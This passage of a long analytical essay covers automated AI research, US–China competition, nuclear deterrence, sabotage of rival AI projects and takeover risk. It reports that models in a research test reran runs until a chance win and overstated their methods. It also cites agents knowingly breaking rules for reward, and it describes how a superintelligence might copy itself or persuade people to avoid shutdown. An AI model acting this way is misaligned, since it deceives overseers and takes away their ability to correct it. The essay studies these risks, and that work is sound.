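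Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of experiments does not speed up, researchers have to work four to nine times faster to make progress two to three times faster, because the required speedup is the square of the overall one. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the required speedup today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

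By the same arithmetic, a tenfold speed-up would require algorithms to improve about 15 to 19 times as fast and researchers to work roughly 200 to 360 times as fast, even if ideas became no harder to find. A large population of AIs doing research might manage this, but human researchers using AI assistants almost certainly could not.

The companies' statements differ on how far they have automated AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company has built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge the results, but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which Cotra thinks it has already crossed. According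 to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google's thresholds for automated research as not reached.

AI does much worse when it has to come up with something new. The research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours each on AI chips and asked them to invent a training technique. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, or 35 per cent ignoring how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups overstated how useful and original the methods were.

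Two newer models could not match the human paper's result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. This suggests that they have trouble both thinking of ideas and carrying them out.

Other tests showed similar weaknesses. In the case studies for *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original researchers rejected both results. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Developers can train a model by trial and error on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Training a model this way to choose promising lines of research is much harder because it may take months to learn whether a choice was good.

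So a company can double its pace while people still choose what to work on. But these failures are weak evidence about 2028, because the models are improving quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of the year.

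### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When they make AI software more efficient, the same chips can run more AI researchers, who improve the software again. Progress accelerates if the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the usual mathematical form of this condition, which researchers at Forethought and elsewhere adapted from the economics of growth. In Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), *A* is the efficiency of AI software, and its rate of improvement is proportional to *A* raised to the power

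1 + *λ* − *β*.

Here *λ* reflects how much additional researchers contribute, given that some duplicate each other's work, and *β* reflects how quickly good ideas run out. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last if *λ* is greater than *β*, and more time if *λ* is smaller.

For example, if *λ* is 0.7, twice as many AI researchers do about 1.6 times as much useful work. If *β* is 0.5, the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much work as the last. So if the last doubling took 12 months, the next takes about ten, and the one after that is shorter still. If *β* is 0.9, the next doubling takes about 14 months instead, and progress gradually slows.

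The loop might not accelerate if the chips available for experiments stay fixed. If experiments matter as much as researchers, as Cotra assumes, this limit halves the effective value of *λ*. In the example, *λ* falls from 0.7 to 0.35, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so the loop fades. Mowshowitz takes METR's report to mean that no such bottleneck has appeared so far, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis.

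In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated a 60 per cent chance that fully automated research would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and only a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten. Hendrycks and colleagues' decade of progress in a year is possible on these estimates, but well above the middle of the range. The estimates rely heavily on the record of research done by people.

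Ord adds that this equation treats every improvement as if it helped immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and start using a new model before it can help build the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time, and illustrates its importance with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computer researchers take two years to double their own speed, they take one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. If this pattern continued, they would become infinitely fast after four years. But if no doubling can take less than a month, growth settles at one doubling a month, which is still extremely fast.

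Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink to almost nothing. A new chipmaking process can take decades to develop and a better training method takes months, while changes that take seconds affect only a small part of what makes an AI capable. If an explosion did begin, he thinks growth might speed up for a while, continue at a steady machine pace and then level off. In July 2026 he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that self-improvement probably would not set off an explosion, and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. After METR's assessment appeared, Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

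The levelling off would let a country in second place nearly catch up. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in efficiency every month and the follower is on the same path six months behind. The leader's AI is then 64 times as efficient for as long as this growth lasts. Once the leader nears the ceiling, the follower keeps improving and almost draws level about six months later. The leader would have to use its advantage before then, or use it to stop the follower from catching up.

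### How far China is behind

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If the United States doubled its pace and China stayed seven months behind, the gap in capability would equal 14 months of progress at the old pace. With a tenfold speed-up, it would equal almost six years.

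Epoch AI's comparison covers only models that companies have released. The researcher Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies keep more powerful models for their own use and run them with far more computing power than customers can. The American lead in automated research could therefore be longer than seven months, or shorter if Chinese companies have unreleased models of their own. Theft of an American model could also quickly eliminate much of the lead.

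The difference in computing power is larger and may matter more. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, a ratio of about five to one, although its data covered only a fraction of the machines. In Ord's equation, with *λ* at 0.7, a country with five times as many chips improves its software about three times as fast from the same starting point. China's lag would then grow in both time and capability, rather than staying at a few months.

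Several competing companies share the United States' AI chips, so a Chinese government that pooled its country's computing power in one project could match any one of them more closely than the national totals suggest. The United States could also pool its computing power, but merging rival companies' research would take time and would be hard to hide.

### From better AI to military power

Some military uses of better AI need little besides software. A government could find flaws in a rival's networks, search satellite pictures it already has, or plan a campaign more quickly. Other uses need factories, because a government would have to manufacture new drones, undersea sensors and missile interceptors, train people or machines to operate them, and deploy them before they could protect anyone.

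What the leading state can do depends largely on how long it has before its rival catches up, which might be six months or a year. Cyberattack is the most plausible route to a sudden advantage. A new fleet of weapons would probably take too long to build unless AI could also speed up construction, and even then the state would first have to build the robots to do the work. Stokes and Mazarr expect construction to be slow for similar reasons.

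A monopoly on a new technology may not give a state a decisive advantage. While only the United States had atomic bombs, it could not keep the Soviet Union from taking control of Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin, partly because it had so few bombs. A country with a new kind of AI and few machines to run it on might be in a similar position.

A big enough lead could make the leading state much richer, and over ten years that wealth could matter more than any particular weapon. The other state would have time to respond to such a gradual change, but it might have no good response.

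### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

A state could become far stronger than China or the United States in every other way and still be unable to attack that country safely. According to Patell and Guest, a state would have a decisive strategic advantage only if it could reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptably disastrous level. Three ways of doing this come up most often.

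| Route | What AI might add | How the other side could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Find and destroy submarines and mobile missiles | Combine faint signals from satellites, sonar and drones | Decoys, random movement, quieter submarines, jamming |
| Shoot down the missiles that survive | Tell warheads from decoys and guide interceptors | More missiles and decoys, or other means of delivery |
| Disable the systems that order a launch | Find unknown flaws in software | Networks cut off from the internet, manual backups, orders given in advance |

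Some evidence supports the first route. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that accurate weapons and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green describe in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) how the US Navy secretly followed Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War. The Soviet Union thus relied for years on submarines that were less hidden than it thought.

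But Soviet leaders learned of the problem, partly through spies, and made their submarines harder to find by building quieter ones and keeping many of them in protected waters near home. Mobile launchers on land have been hard to find too. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States controlled the skies over Iraq and flew many missions against its mobile missiles. The official American study found no firm proof that aircraft had destroyed even one launcher, and many of the reported hits were probably on decoys or other vehicles. Today's sensors are far better, but a decoy is still much cheaper than the weapon sent to destroy it.

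Cost also limits missile defence. In 2025 the United States had 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles aimed at its territory. Interceptors of this type had hit their targets in a little over half of tests, even though the crews knew the tests were coming. Better AI could improve the hit rate but would not supply more interceptors.

A state could launch a cyberattack without first building factories, but parts of a nuclear force can work without networks. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass on launch orders after its leaders were dead. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to defeat arrangements like these, including some it did not know about.

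Fearon concludes that AGI will not make a disarming first strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power, or make a perfect defence possible. His reasons, as listed in the introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, are that the task is very complex, nobody can test it under real conditions, and the defender has many ways to respond. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment examine the same three routes in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (2025) and reach a similar conclusion. Patell and Guest report that a forthcoming study by Coates also finds it unlikely that sole possession of powerful AI would bring a decisive advantage, because many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

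These arguments are strong because an attacker has to succeed almost completely. Suppose China could fire 300 nuclear warheads at the United States. If an American first strike destroyed 95 per cent of them and defences stopped 80 per cent of the rest, an average of three would still reach their targets. If the strike destroyed 99 per cent and defences stopped 90 per cent of the rest, there would be about a 26 per cent chance that at least one got through. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent, the strike and defences together would have to leave each warhead with only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of getting through.

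That calculation treats each warhead separately, but a single mistake could leave many intact. Suppose an American strike is certain to destroy all of China's arsenal except one submarine with 12 missiles, which it has a 10 per cent chance of missing. If the submarine survived and fired all its missiles, defences that stop 80 per cent of missiles would probably still let at least one through. The overall chance of losing a city would then be about 9 per cent, even with the rest of the arsenal destroyed.

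Political leaders have generally considered the loss of even one city unacceptable. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote in 1969 that any real leader would see a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder. For decades China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the continental United States, but American leaders still treated war with China as a nuclear danger.

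All this applies best to weapons and methods that people already understand. A superintelligence might discover a new way to find submarines, and the other side could not prepare a specific countermeasure in advance. It could still take general precautions, such as building more warheads or spreading them among different kinds of weapons. But these take years, so a state that waited until its rival had automated AI research might be too late.

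Nuclear weapons also don't deter every kind of pressure. China would probably not start a nuclear war because it was losing markets, allies or a trade dispute, or because a series of cyberattacks had slowed its economy. Fearon worries that AGI could help outsiders undermine a country's social cohesion, and a government could use it this way against a rival. The leading state could therefore gain a lot of influence over China without being able to conquer it. This would be bad for China's leaders, but far short of the permanent dominance that would justify a desperate attack, unless they expected it to end in their overthrow.

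### A mistaken belief can be enough

Governments will act on what they think AI can do, as Mueller emphasises. An official might give the first three claims chances of 70, 70 and 50 per cent. If he thinks there is only a 5 per cent chance that AI could then overcome nuclear retaliation, he puts the chance of dominance at about 1 per cent. If he thinks that chance is 50 per cent, his estimate of dominance rises to about 12 per cent. A change in his view of submarines and missile defence can therefore change his estimate tenfold, even if he learns nothing new about AI research.

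In an extreme example of such fear, the KGB ran a large operation called RYaN in the early 1980s to look for signs that the United States was preparing a nuclear attack. According to a declassified American review from 1990, RYaN used a computer model that scored Soviet power against American power, which was set at 100. Soviet officials thought a score of about 60 was enough for safety, but in 1984 the score was 45. The United States was not planning an attack, but the seemingly objective score made Soviet fears look more reasonable.

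Soviet leaders feared the space-based missile shield that President Reagan proposed in 1983, which never came close to working as he described. Soviet scientists helped persuade Mikhail Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures could defeat it. Chinese scientists today could similarly reassure their leaders about a rival's lead in AI, if the leaders trusted them and there were time for a proper study.

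The leading state could also be mistaken, since its own AI might wrongly predict that a disarming strike would work. In the Epoch AI test, the models kept trying until they got a good result by chance, so officials should be careful with such predictions. Nobody can rehearse a nuclear first strike, so officials would have to rely on simulations, and an AI that exaggerated its results could make the simulations look much more certain than they were.

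Even a government that doubted the danger might, as a precaution, prepare to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before it knew whether the warning was real. The Pentagon has reported that China is already developing this ability. The ability would make a surprise attack on China less likely to succeed, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted.

Uncertainty could also make a government more patient. Patell and Guest note that China might expect any American advantage to be temporary, either because it would catch up in AI or because it had other strengths. China would then only need to believe that its nuclear forces would survive the next few years. Chinese leaders can count their warheads and test their missiles, but the Soviet experience shows they could be wrong about whether their submarines are still hidden.

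## Whether a rival could detect the threshold and stop the project

A threat of sabotage deters a state only if its rivals would probably notice a bid for dominance in time and could then stop it. If rivals have a 90 per cent chance of noticing and then a 90 per cent chance of stopping the project, it still goes ahead 19 per cent of the time. If both chances are 70 per cent, it goes ahead about half the time. In that case, the earlier formula for deterrence implies that, for a prize worth 40, sabotage would have to inflict a loss of about 42 on top of the lost project, which is more than the prize is worth.

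### What an outsider could see

Companies would automate research inside laboratories that already use AI for much of their work. A foreign government might look for these signs, listed roughly in the order they would appear.

| Sign | When it would appear | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New data centres, chip purchases and power supplies | Often years ahead | The same equipment serves ordinary customers |
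| Researchers who stop publishing | Perhaps months or years ahead | Companies also keep commercial secrets |
| Computing power moving from customers to research | As automation begins | Hard to see without a source inside |
| AI systems deciding what to research | At the threshold | Visible only inside the company, and a matter of degree |
| Much better products | Possibly months afterwards | Companies may keep their best models to themselves |

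The earliest signs are also the least specific. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. He was right, but he could not tell from the silence how far they had got.

For now, foreign governments can learn a good deal from public sources. METR has published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic, and OpenAI has announced when it hopes to have an automated researcher. But these disclosures are voluntary, and a government that expected sabotage would probably end them. Public information could therefore become scarce just as a company approached the threshold.

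Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that MAIM requires better observation than either country can manage. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to count, but new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much. His example is R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after developing it for far less than leading American models cost. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. R1 did not put China ahead, and finding it required no spying because DeepSeek published it. It is still good evidence that a country can monitor a rival's chips closely and miss advances in how the rival uses them.

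The number of projects also makes detection difficult. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories developing frontier models, and several more in Europe. He still suspects that China has the easier task, because Western laboratories have poor security and Chinese ones are harder to infiltrate, although Chinese companies publish many of their models. If he is right, the United States is more likely than China to misjudge its rival.

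A state that misjudges a rival's AI project could miss a real bid for dominance or attack a rival that isn't making one. In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is pulling ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud service.

False alarms could be common even if a state's intelligence agency were good. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in any year that a rival is fully automating its research. The agency raises the alarm 80 per cent of the time when this is true and 10 per cent of the time when it is not. In 100 such years, it would raise eight correct alarms and nine false ones on average. It would judge the rival correctly in 89 of those years, but a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong more than half the time.

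### Drawing a red line

A nuclear launch is hard to mistake for anything else. Wildeford and Delaney point out that AI development has no such clear signal, because a country can approach superintelligence in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Even a rival that could see every step might not be able to tell how dangerous the resulting system was.

In his analysis for MIRI, David Abecassis adds that a company can get closer to automated research without trying to. A model that is better at programming will usually be better at AI research too, so a red line that covered every relevant model would forbid much ordinary progress. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model more capable after its main training ends.

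If Anthropic and Ajeya Cotra can disagree about whether the company has crossed a threshold it set for itself, a foreign intelligence service could hardly be certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the start of an intelligence recursion is a usable red line for MAIM. They agree that a threat tied to a term as vague as "AGI" would not work, but deny that a line has to be exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without specifying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the power grid. Delaney similarly points out that NATO has not defined exactly what a Russian jet must do before a member shoots it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot.

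These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but in both the violation would be easy to see. If the American grid went down, everyone would know, and the government could take its time deciding how to respond. A government watching a rival's AI research would have to act before the harm occurred, perhaps without being sure that the rival had done anything unusual. The American nuclear threat also makes MAIM more dangerous because, as Wildeford and Delaney note, a Chinese cyberattack on an American AI project could risk a nuclear response.

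Abecassis also finds the proposal circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a state needs something like inspections before it can credibly threaten to punish what happens inside a laboratory. It could threaten other targets until the rival let inspectors in, though this would look like blackmail and might start a war. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with a rough threshold and make it more precise through continuing talks, which is a reasonable answer if the two sides have years to negotiate.

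Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which outsiders could see. But the United States and China already have large data centres, so a government adopting this line now would have to demand that its rival stop expanding its data centres or dismantle them.

### How long a rival would have to respond

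A recursion might also finish before anyone could respond. Abecassis argues that a state that waits until its rival has put automated researchers to work is responding as late as possible. Hendrycks and Khoja think he is worried about a recursion lasting days or weeks, and they reply that in most projections it would take months to years to produce superintelligence.

On a rough timetable, a government might need six weeks to notice and confirm what its rival is doing, and another six to decide on a response and deliver a warning. Each escalation in sabotage might then take eight weeks, including time for the rival to back down.

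| Length of the transition | Time left after confirmation | Time left after the warning | Steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 98 weeks | 92 weeks | Eleven |
| Six months | 20 weeks | 14 weeks | One |
| Three weeks | None | None | None |

If the transition took two years, a government could start with the mildest measures and see whether they worked, but six months would allow only one attempt, which is a reason to choose a severe measure. A three-week transition would end before the government had confirmed that it was happening. A government that expected such a fast transition would have to act before the recursion began, when the evidence is vaguer and false alarms are more likely.

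Governments can move faster than this. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba six days after he learned of the Soviet missiles there. But he had photographs of the missiles, and no photograph could show a rival state that an AI system had taken over a project's research agenda.

Experience so far supports Hendrycks and Khoja. Anthropic's speed-up has lasted many months, and people still direct the research. But the most important period comes after people stop directing it, and that period could be much shorter than the one leading up to it. Delaney also notes that MAIM depends on the transition happening at a moderate speed. If it is very fast, China may be caught off guard, and if it is very slow, the United States may never get far enough ahead for China to need to intervene.

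### What Stuxnet achieved

A state that noticed in time would still have to do lasting damage. The best-known case of covert sabotage against a strategic programme is Stuxnet, malware that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. In 2009 and 2010 it damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Abecassis estimates that it damaged about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. That fits a 2010 estimate by the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges.

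Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years, but that other experts were sceptical. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that any effect was small and temporary, because Iran's uranium enrichment capacity grew while Stuxnet was supposed to be slowing it. She thought the attack might even have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses that it then fixed.

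The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows how fast Iran would have expanded without Stuxnet. Iran's centrifuges often broke down anyway. Even if output rose, Stuxnet could have kept it from rising further. The officials who gave the higher estimates also had a reason to think well of their own operation.

Sanger traced the operation back to 2006, so the attackers had worked on it for years before the damage became apparent. A state that wanted to sabotage a six-month recursion would therefore need to do most of its preparation before the recursion began.

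Sabotaged AI software might be easier to restore than broken centrifuges. Developers monitor a model closely during training, and Abecassis expects them to notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. But Delaney thinks that if China tampered with an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might not trust the model with military tasks, and so could not safely use it to gain a strategic advantage.

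Temporary sabotage can also be useful. If China is seven months behind and sabotage delays American companies by six months, the American lead shrinks to one month. But if the United States retaliates and delays China by six months as well, the lead returns to seven. Abecassis reports that in war games the two countries often sabotage each other in this way, and both keep advancing, but more slowly. He has not yet seen even unrestricted cyberattacks or physical strikes halt AI development in a game.

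### The 2026 attacks on data centres

Drones have recently hit data centres in two wars. In one, Iran attacked Amazon's cloud facilities in the Gulf on 1 March 2026. Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Banks and payment platforms were among the businesses that lost services.

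Recovery went worse than Amazon had hoped. In April a second group of facilities in Bahrain failed, which took Amazon's whole Bahrain region offline. At the end of that month, the company expected restoration to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. In September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones, and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

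Most customers had moved elsewhere by then. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that these customers had restored backups or copied data they could still reach. Amazon had committed $220 billion to capital spending that year, most of it for new infrastructure. So the attack disabled particular sites for more than six months but did little to reduce Amazon's total capacity.

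Ukraine's attacks on Russia in October came closer to a test of sabotage against AI. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists strikes on five data centres in 11 days. Three belonged to the technology company Yandex, which had practised for losing one of its six data centres but not for losing three in four days. Those three housed all of Yandex's working supercomputers, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters story. Yandex had not said whether the supercomputers were damaged.

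The sites hit in October held about 11 per cent of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). A month later most services were working again, though full repairs could take up to six months. Yandex recovered about 97 per cent of the affected customer data. The company said the rest belonged to customers without backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026).

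The damage to Russian AI may last longer than the damage to ordinary services, because Yandex's supercomputers use American Nvidia chips, which sanctions make hard to replace. But Russia was already far behind, and Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, expects the strikes to have minimal effect on the global race.

Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter an attack on data centres inside its territory. However, Russia and Ukraine had been at war for more than four years, and each had been attacking the other's infrastructure. A Chinese attack on a data centre in Texas in peacetime would be a much larger step.

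Both campaigns show that cheap weapons can disable large, poorly defended buildings for months. But the campaigns are weak evidence about an AI project that had prepared for an attack. A government could spread such a project over many sites, protect them better and keep copies of everything essential.

### Destroying chips without destroying the project

An AI research programme needs models, people and chips. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are easy to copy. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up about two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. An attacker is therefore unlikely to destroy every copy, so chips are the more promising target.

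The chips are concentrated in a few places. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres are too large and produce too much heat to put underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe planned American campuses that would each use several gigawatts of power, including an 11-gigawatt site in Texas. They warn that such campuses put enormous economic and military value into a handful of fixed sites. They add that most American and Chinese facilities will be inside their own countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks.

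Even so, an attacker might have to destroy a large share of a country's chips to slow its research much. In Ord's equation, with *λ* at 0.7, losing 11 per cent of the chips slows research by about 8 per cent, losing half slows it by 38 per cent, and losing four-fifths slows it by about two-thirds.

Those figures assume that an attack would cut computing power for research by the same proportion as the total. A government could protect research by reassigning chips that serve customers. If a company uses a fifth of its computing power for research and an attack destroys half of the total, the company can still continue research at the old rate by dropping many of its customers. In practice, some of the surviving chips would be in the wrong place or too poorly connected for large training runs. Still, a country's commercial AI industry gives it a reserve that Iran's nuclear programme never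 had.

Blocking the supply of new chips would work more slowly, because existing chips would keep running for years. It could delay a two-year transition but would come too late to affect a three-week one.

Spreading chips across several sites would make physical attack harder. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, so a developer does not need to keep every chip in one building. Delaney thinks the United States might continue through distributed training or in hardened underground sites, but he expects the move to take enough time and money that China might catch up. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop sustained attacks by cheap drones.

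Attacks are already pushing data centre owners towards concealment. Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* reports that Yandex has opened secret sites since the October strikes, and the same outlet reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres. An attack that gains six months may therefore make the rival harder to watch and harder to hit again, as Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraq after the Osirak raid.

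### Stealing the model instead

A state that is behind may be able to steal its rival's model instead of destroying the project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warned that American frontier AI research was vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, particularly by China. AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI companies' safety practices, judged that neither Anthropic nor its competitors were on track to be able to stop the most capable states from stealing model weights by 2027. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to.

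Theft narrows the gap with the rival and is less likely than sabotage to start a war. A stolen model is also excellent evidence of how far the rival has got. One reply to Wildeford and Delaney's article treats theft as a kind of sabotage, since both reduce the leader's advantage.

If China stole an American model but had far fewer chips, it would not stay level for long. According to Ord's equation, with a fifth of the American total it would improve the same model about a third as fast. If the American version doubled in efficiency every month and this ratio held, after six months it would be 64 times as efficient as the model China stole, and the Chinese version only four times. China would be behind by a factor of 16 and would have to steal again to catch up.

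Theft also weakens the leader's reasons to race, because a rival may soon share whatever the leader gains. But theft could make an existing race more reckless. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with enmity at 0.5, a theft that cut the leader's advantage from 0.2 to 0.05 would raise the risk of disaster from 60 to 90 per cent, because the leader could no longer do much safety work without being overtaken.

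Better security is the obvious response, but its timing could be dangerous. As long as China can see into American laboratories and copy their models, it has less reason to attack. If the United States closed off that access just as it began to automate research fully, China would lose its best source of information and its easiest way to catch up at once. Chinese leaders might take the new security as a sign that full automation had begun. Tightening security years earlier would be less alarming, but it would also remove some of the vulnerability that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on.

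Stealing the model does not help a government whose main fear is that the rival's AI will escape control. With the values used earlier, China's expected loss is 20 from American dominance (*q* × *L*) and another 10 from an escaped American AI (*m* × *M*). Theft could reduce the first loss, but the American project would continue, and China would also have a dangerous system of its own to control.

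## How the risk of conflict compares with the risk of misalignment

A government might attack a rival's AI project because it fears defeat or an AI that nobody controls. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues argue that a race between the United States and China would risk defeat, war and loss of control. Past arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new. It would come from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its developers or users intended. Rendall and colleagues think loss of control could be far worse than defeat or war.

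### Harm and recovery

| | Defeat | War | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who suffers | Mainly the losing country | Both countries, and others if the war is nuclear | Everyone |
| Range of harm | From lost influence to foreign domination | From a few damaged data centres to nuclear war | From a contained incident to human extinction |
| Chance of recovery | Poor if the winner can suppress all resistance | Good after a limited war, much worse after a nuclear one | None if the AI can always resist correction |
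| What has to exist first | AI that gives one country a lasting advantage | Fear of such AI | Misaligned AI strong enough to resist people |

The harm from conflict over AI could range from minor to enormous. When drones hit data centres in 2026, the owners could mostly work around the damage. At the other extreme, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Nature Food* that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through starvation. A war with China might kill fewer, because China has far fewer warheads than Russia. But even after the worst nuclear war, any survivors would still decide what to do next.

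The harm from misalignment could also be small. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to obtain a reward. People can still correct such systems. A superintelligence would have a reason to prevent correction, since it could not achieve its goals if switched off. It might copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. Rendall and colleagues conclude that people could stop it only before it became superintelligent. They add that this could create a security dilemma between people and AI, in which each side fears that the other will act first.

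How much permanence matters depends partly on values. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today may consider a full nuclear war nearly as bad as an AI takeover. Someone who also cares about all future generations may consider a permanent takeover ten times worse than nuclear war. They would then consider a 1 per cent chance of takeover as bad as a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war.

Defeat could be permanent too, if the winner used AI to entrench a dictatorship. But Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower dictators at home. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives some support to this worry. If AI progresses rapidly, the median AI expert on its panel sees about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian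 by 2040.

### Why conflict might come first

A misaligned AI can take control only if it is extremely capable, but a war over AI needs only existing weapons and leaders frightened enough to use them. Rendall and colleagues warn that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI says the closest parallel is the early Cold War, when governments were still adapting to powerful new technologies and survived several close calls with a good deal of luck.

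War might also come before advanced AI for reasons largely unrelated to AI. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, surveyed almost 450 geopolitics experts in November and December 2025 for its *Global Foresight 2036*. Seventy per cent predicted a conflict over Taiwan within ten years, up from 65 per cent a year earlier, according to Semafor. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that AI forecasters mostly leave this possibility out without saying so. A war over Taiwan could delay both automated research and its dangers.

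In a 2026 survey of 111 national security practitioners, presented in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, 54 per cent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 33 per cent expected AI to be operating irrecoverably beyond human control within ten years. The 54 per cent would include anyone who expected even a very slight increase in the risk of escalation, so these figures do not show that conflict is the greater danger. On nuclear weapons, most respondents worried more about a mistake, such as a faulty AI-assisted warning, than about a deliberate attack.

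The argument that conflict will come before misalignment depends on leaders fearing AI capabilities before they exist, as Soviet leaders feared Reagan's missile shield. Burdette and Demelash consider a war over AGI unlikely. But if leaders became frightened only when a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly, the risk of war would rise just as misalignment was becoming most dangerous.

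### A slow rise followed by a fast one

AI progress may come in two phases: a slow one while people direct the research, and a much faster one once AI systems do.

The slow phase gives a rival time to notice what is happening and respond by copying the leader's methods, acquiring more chips or stealing models. If the rival catches up, it has less reason to attack. But it can also spend those years breaking into the leader's networks, choosing targets and planning strikes. A rival that has not caught up when the fast phase begins may therefore have a strong motive to attack and a plan for doing so.

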